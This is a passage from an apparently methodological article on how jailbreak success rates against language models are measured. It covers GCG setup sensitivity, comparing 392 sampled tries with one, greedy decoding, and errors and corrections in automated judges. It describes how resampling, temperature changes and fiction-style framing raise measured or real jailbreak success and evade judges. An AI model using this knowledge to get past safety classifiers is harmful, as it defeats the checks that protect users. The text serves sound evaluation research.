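Small differences in setup can also change the measured success rate. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG, an attack that uses gradients to search for text to add to a request, against one Llama model on 100 prompts. They varied details such as the template around the prompt and the numerical precision of the model's weights. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85% across five reasonable setups, and fell to 47% when they left out the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation).

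Some of the 14-point range could be chance. Five equally good setups, each tested on its own sample of 100 prompts, would typically score about 10 points apart from lowest to highest. The drop to 47% is too large to explain this way, and so is a gap on an older Llama model, where the attack reached 91% when the code handled one invisible whitespace token correctly and 63% when it didn't. A researcher who made this mistake while reimplementing an old attack would give the new one a spurious 28-point lead.

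Beyer and colleagues also give reasons for using small datasets. With default settings, GCG needs 256,000 forward passes through the model for every prompt, so larger datasets would require too much computation for many academic groups. Large effects are visible even in small datasets. In one earlier study, 50 prompts were enough to show that attacks tailored to each model succeed very often. They cite evidence that 100 well-chosen questions can stand in for a general-knowledge test of more than 15,000 questions.

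These are good arguments for exploratory work, but they don't help when the gains are small. With 50 prompts, an unpaired comparison can reliably detect only differences of about 28 points or more. Pairing the results by prompt would help, though probably not enough to detect a gain of one or two points. The result about 100 questions concerns what models know, not how they respond to attacks. As a sensible compromise, Beyer and colleagues suggest giving each dataset a small fixed subset for trying out ideas and using the full set for main claims.

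### Comparing 392 tries with one

The number of tries can matter far more than the noise. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published comparison by Huang and colleagues of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. The new attack changed only the settings that control how the model samples its answers, and had a success rate of 0.89, compared with 0.31 for the older attack, GCG.

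For each prompt, the new attack generated eight answers under each of 49 settings, or 392 in all. A scoring model picked the most promising answer, and the judge ruled on that one. The GCG evaluation used one answer per prompt. The new attack's success rate is therefore close to an "at least one of k" rate with k = 392, while GCG's is a single-try rate. If each answer to a prompt had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time.

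Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to judging two medical treatments by survival over different numbers of years. A fairer test would give GCG 392 tries as well, for instance by using 392 of the 500 candidate prompts its search goes through.

They then reran the experiment to find out how much the sampling settings contributed. They generated 49 answers per prompt for 100 prompts under each of the 49 settings, and also tried higher temperatures than the original study. On the 13B model, single-try success stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose steadily with temperature. On the smaller 7B model, single-try success itself rose with temperature.

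The average success rate can stay flat while the retry rate climbs because successes are spread across more prompts. At higher temperatures, many prompts that had often succeeded did so less often, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. Suppose that at a low temperature 20 of 100 prompts always succeed and the other 80 never do. At a higher temperature, 16 always succeed, 80 succeed 5% of the time and four never do. The single-try rate is 20% in both cases, but the share of prompts expected to succeed at least once in 49 tries rises from 20% to about 90%.

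The last part of their study used no attacks. They took 160 prompts from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and submitted each one unmodified to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, at a temperature of 2.0. The judge flagged at least one answer for 83% of the prompts. The best method in the earlier comparison, which also allowed about 50 tries, had reached 88% on this model, and most of the others were below 60%.

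The two figures come from different judges, so the five-point gap means little. Many of the 160 prompts were also hardly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten on political activities against OpenAI's usage policy and found that complying would clearly break it for only one. Even so, if a method needs 50 tries to reach 60%, that result does not show that its changes to the prompt achieve anything. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that any new jailbreak scored by its best result in k tries be required to beat k plain resamples of the original prompt, which is the same control as scoring unaltered images k times.

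### Greedy decoding and fixed seeds

Many evaluators avoid sampling noise by using greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most likely token. Beyer and colleagues describe this as the dominant practice in jailbreak research. Greedy decoding makes the result repeatable, but most chatbots sample their answers, so the evaluator is measuring a different system from the one people use.

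Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some prompt 5% of the time and refuses otherwise. Greedy decoding will probably produce a refusal every time, so the evaluator will record a success probability of zero no matter how often they repeat the test. But a user who sends the prompt to the deployed model 50 times has a 92% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

The choice can also change which model looks safer. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) found in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* that evaluations based on a single greedy answer overestimate robustness, and that sampling more answers raised success rates by up to 37 points for the same amount of computation. Under one attack, Gemma 3 1B looked more robust than Llama 3.1 8B with one answer per prompt and less robust with 50. The same experiments suggest caution about the 83% above. On Llama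 3.1 8B, success peaked near a temperature of 1 and dropped sharply beyond it because the answers became incoherent, so some of the answers flagged at a temperature of 2.0 may have been nonsense that the judge mistook for compliance.

A fixed seed also makes the result repeatable without changing the expected success rate. Greedy decoding is biased, and changing the seed doesn't remove that bias.

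Greedy decoding may not be repeatable. Chouldechova and colleagues included a setting in which the model could choose only the single most likely token, and still got different answers to the same prompt. In one case, two answers were identical for about 30 words, until one continued with "behavior" and the other with "thoughts and behaviors". They suspect that the differences came from low-precision arithmetic and the way their software split the model across several graphics cards. An evaluator who assumes that greedy answers have no noise can test that assumption by generating each answer twice.

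### How judge errors bias the success rate

Let a be the true attack success rate, the share of answers that really are harmful under the stated definition. The judge's true positive rate, TPR, is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its false positive rate, FPR, is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result for one answer per prompt:

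expected measured rate = TPR · a + FPR · (1 − a)

In their example, two systems are equally safe, with a = 0.5, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. Yet one system has an expected score of 0.46 and the other 0.60. The error rates behind those scores follow from the formula:

| | True rate | TPR | FPR | Judge accuracy | Expected measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 80% | 0.46 |
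| System B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 80% | 0.60 |

The judge is more lenient with system A and flags more of system B's outputs, both correctly and incorrectly. Overall accuracy does not show this difference because the two kinds of error offset each other.

More data makes the evaluator more certain of a difference that doesn't exist. An unpaired test of the 14-point gap would give z = 2.4 on average with 150 prompts and one answer each, and z = 7.7 with 1,500 prompts. Scoring each prompt many times, or pairing the results by prompt, also shrinks the standard error but leaves the gap at 14 points.

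If the judge has the same error rates on both attacks, its errors shrink the measured gap instead. The expected gap is the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. System A's error rates make this factor 0.6, so a true gain of 2 points would appear as 1.2 points and take almost three times as many prompts to detect.

There is little reason to expect judges to treat all answers identically, because attacks change how answers read. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 labelled answers in other styles while keeping their meaning. A human annotator gave the storytelling versions the same labels as the originals. But one widely used judge, the classifier from the HarmBench test suite, missed 36% of the harmful answers in that style, compared with 12% of the originals. An attack that frames its request as fiction could lose about a quarter of its measured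 successes this way. Chouldechova and colleagues describe the opposite risk, that attacks which add meaningless text to the prompt may lead the model to produce confused answers that the judge wrongly flags as harmful.

Beyer and colleagues found a case in which judge errors changed a conclusion. Guan and colleagues had tested OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful prompts. According to the automated judge, o1 responded safely to 87.5% and Claude to 78.9%, a significant difference (p ≈ 0.004). According to human labels, the figures were 92% and 90%, and the difference was not significant (p ≈ 0.38). The judge's errors lowered Claude's score by about 11 points and o1's by 4.5. The judge's percentages are approximate because Beyer and colleagues read them off a chart. They also note that larger internal datasets supported the original paper's main conclusion.

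### How often judges are wrong

Published estimates of judge quality range from excellent to useless, partly because they come from different kinds of answers.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges with human majority votes on 596 answers. A dedicated classifier found 97.4% of the harmful answers, and 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Three general chat models used as judges were also mostly right when they flagged an answer, but they found only 6% to 65% of the harmful ones. The measured success rate equals the true rate times the share of harmful answers the judge finds, divided by the share of its flags that are correct. On the same answers, the success rate measured with the classifier would be about 1.17 times the true rate, and the rate measured with the worst chat model would be less than a tenth of the true rate.

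Without human labels, researchers can still measure how much two judges disagree. Beyer and colleagues had the HarmBench classifier and another common judge, StrongREJECT, score about 5.3 million answers from 25 models under ten attacks. StrongREJECT gave lower success rates, as its stricter definition would suggest, but the gap varied, reaching 25 percentage points for some attacks and 24 for some models, which is enough to change a ranking.

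*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives the most negative assessment of judges. It used 6,642 human labels, covering 100 harmful requests, four language models and five attacks. Human readers rated each answer from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted 3 or more as harmful. The paper then compared four judges with the human labels on a subset that had equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. Average accuracy was 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures), only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Under one attack, one judge's scores for one model's answers separated harmful from harmless slightly worse than chance.

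The readers saw only answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful, and they rated 1,437 of these as harmful and 5,205 as harmless. (The paper attaches the percentages to the wrong counts, but it also reports that the lowest ratings were the most common, which fits the counts given here.) This selection leaves out nearly all the plain refusals, which are the easiest answers to judge. Suppose a judge correctly labels 900 plain refusals and half of 100 doubtful answers. It is 95% accurate overall but no better than chance on the doubtful answers. If 20 of those 100 are harmful and the judge flags 50, it reports a success rate of 5% when the true rate is 2%.

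Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, found much better results than the audit did. Mu tested six judges on two human-labelled sets. The best was JADES, which breaks each request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each. It judged 92.3% of answers correctly in the first set and 95.2% in the second, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. The second set contained no refusals, so easy refusals can't fully explain the difference from the audit. The audit didn't test JADES, but both studies tested the HarmBench classifier, which Mu found to be 88.3% accurate on the first set.

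The attacks and the labelling rules also differed. The audit's readers counted an answer as harmful if it showed intent to comply, even when the instructions wouldn't have worked. Mu's results warrant some caution because each set came from a paper that also introduced one of the six judges, although JADES did best on both sets.

The audit therefore shows that a flagged answer can be weak evidence of a harmful one, and that a judge's accuracy on one dataset is a poor guide to its accuracy on a new attack. It doesn't show that judges guess at random on ordinary test data. Even within a single project, a judge can make one kind of error far more often than the other. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, checked their judge against 600 human labels and found 2.3% false positives but 23.6% false negatives, with different rates for different models. They call a jailbreak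 universal if its success rate exceeds 75% in some area of misuse. If those average error rates held everywhere, a jailbreak would need a true success rate of about 98% for its expected measured rate to reach 75%.

### False positives over many tries

A false positive rate that hardly matters for one answer can dominate a test with many. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 tries is:

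1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39%

If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, the chance of at least one false alarm in 392 tries is 98%. At the 3.9% false positive rate that Mu measured for the best judge on answers without refusals, 50 tries would give a false alarm for 86% of prompts. A rate of 3.5% would be enough to produce the 83% from plain resampling, even if the model had never given a harmful answer.

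These figures assume that the judge errs independently on each answer. If the judge always misreads answers to the same few prompts and is right about the rest, extra tries add no further false alarms. Real judges probably fall between these two cases. Plain refusals should cause fewer false alarms than the answers in Mu's second set.

The audit found signs of this effect. It corrected each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people rated harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 tries per prompt, had the highest uncorrected rate but dropped to last place after the correction. The correction removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful answers that the judge missed.

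Beyer and colleagues recommend checking at least a small sample of answers, such as 100, for every new attack or defence. That can reveal a badly broken judge, but it isn't enough for a test with many tries. If the judge wrongly flags none of 100 harmless answers, its false positive rate could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of three. At that rate, 50 tries would produce false alarms for 78% of prompts. It is safer to read the flagged answers. For an "at least one success" rate, a reader can stop at the first truly harmful answer to each prompt, but has to read all the flagged answers before recording a failure.

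### Correcting for the judge

When people have labelled some of the answers, the evaluator can estimate TPR and FPR and solve the earlier formula for the true rate:

a = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to language models. For the two systems above, it gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.6 = 0.5 and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.6 = 0.5.

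The correction removes the bias but adds noise, because TPR and FPR are themselves estimates. With n judged answers, m₁ labelled answers that are harmful and m₀ that are harmless, Lee and colleagues give the variance, here with p for the measured rate:

Var(a) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − a)² · FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + a² · TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

For system A, with 1,000 prompts and one answer each, the uncorrected interval is ±3.1 points, centred on the wrong value. Correcting it with 100 labelled answers of each kind centres it on the right value but widens it to ±10.5 points. More prompts would hardly narrow the corrected interval, since most of its variance comes from the labels. Lee and colleagues reduce this variance by first labelling about ten answers of each kind, then using the remaining labels on whichever kind contributes more uncertainty.

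Estimating the judge's error rates once and using them for every system saves labels, but it can be worse than no correction, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. If the evaluator applies system A's error rates to system B, the corrected rate for B is (0.60 − 0.16)/0.6, or 73%, and the false gap grows from 14 points to 23. Dividing by TPR − FPR magnifies any mismatch between the judge's error rates on the two systems, especially when the judge is poor.

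In Fiedler's example, judges marked two language models' answers to biology questions as right or wrong. For one judge, TPR − FPR was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. A comparison that assumed the same error rates for both models ranked the less accurate model higher on these questions, with high confidence. Fiedler recommends reporting TPR − FPR separately for each model, with an interval, before relying on a corrected comparison. The same reasoning applies to comparing two attacks on one model, because each attack can change the style of the answers.

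A second kind of estimator held up better in Fiedler's simulations when the judge was poor. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to reduce their noise:

estimate = human rate on labelled answers + λ · (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on labelled answers)

The evaluator chooses λ to minimise the variance. If the judge doesn't help, λ is close to zero and the estimate is close to the human result. Lee and colleagues point out that such estimators can be biased when the labelled answers differ systematically from the ones under test. An evaluator comparing two attacks can avoid this bias by labelling a random sample of each attack's answers.

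Labeling answers separately for each attack can take many labels, however. Suppose the judge's error rates for both attacks are those of system A, and people label 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers for each attack. After the Rogan–Gladen correction, uncertainty about the judge's error rates alone gives the difference between the attacks a standard deviation of 6.6 points. Detecting a true gain of 2 points would take roughly 85 times as many labels, even with unlimited prompts and answers.
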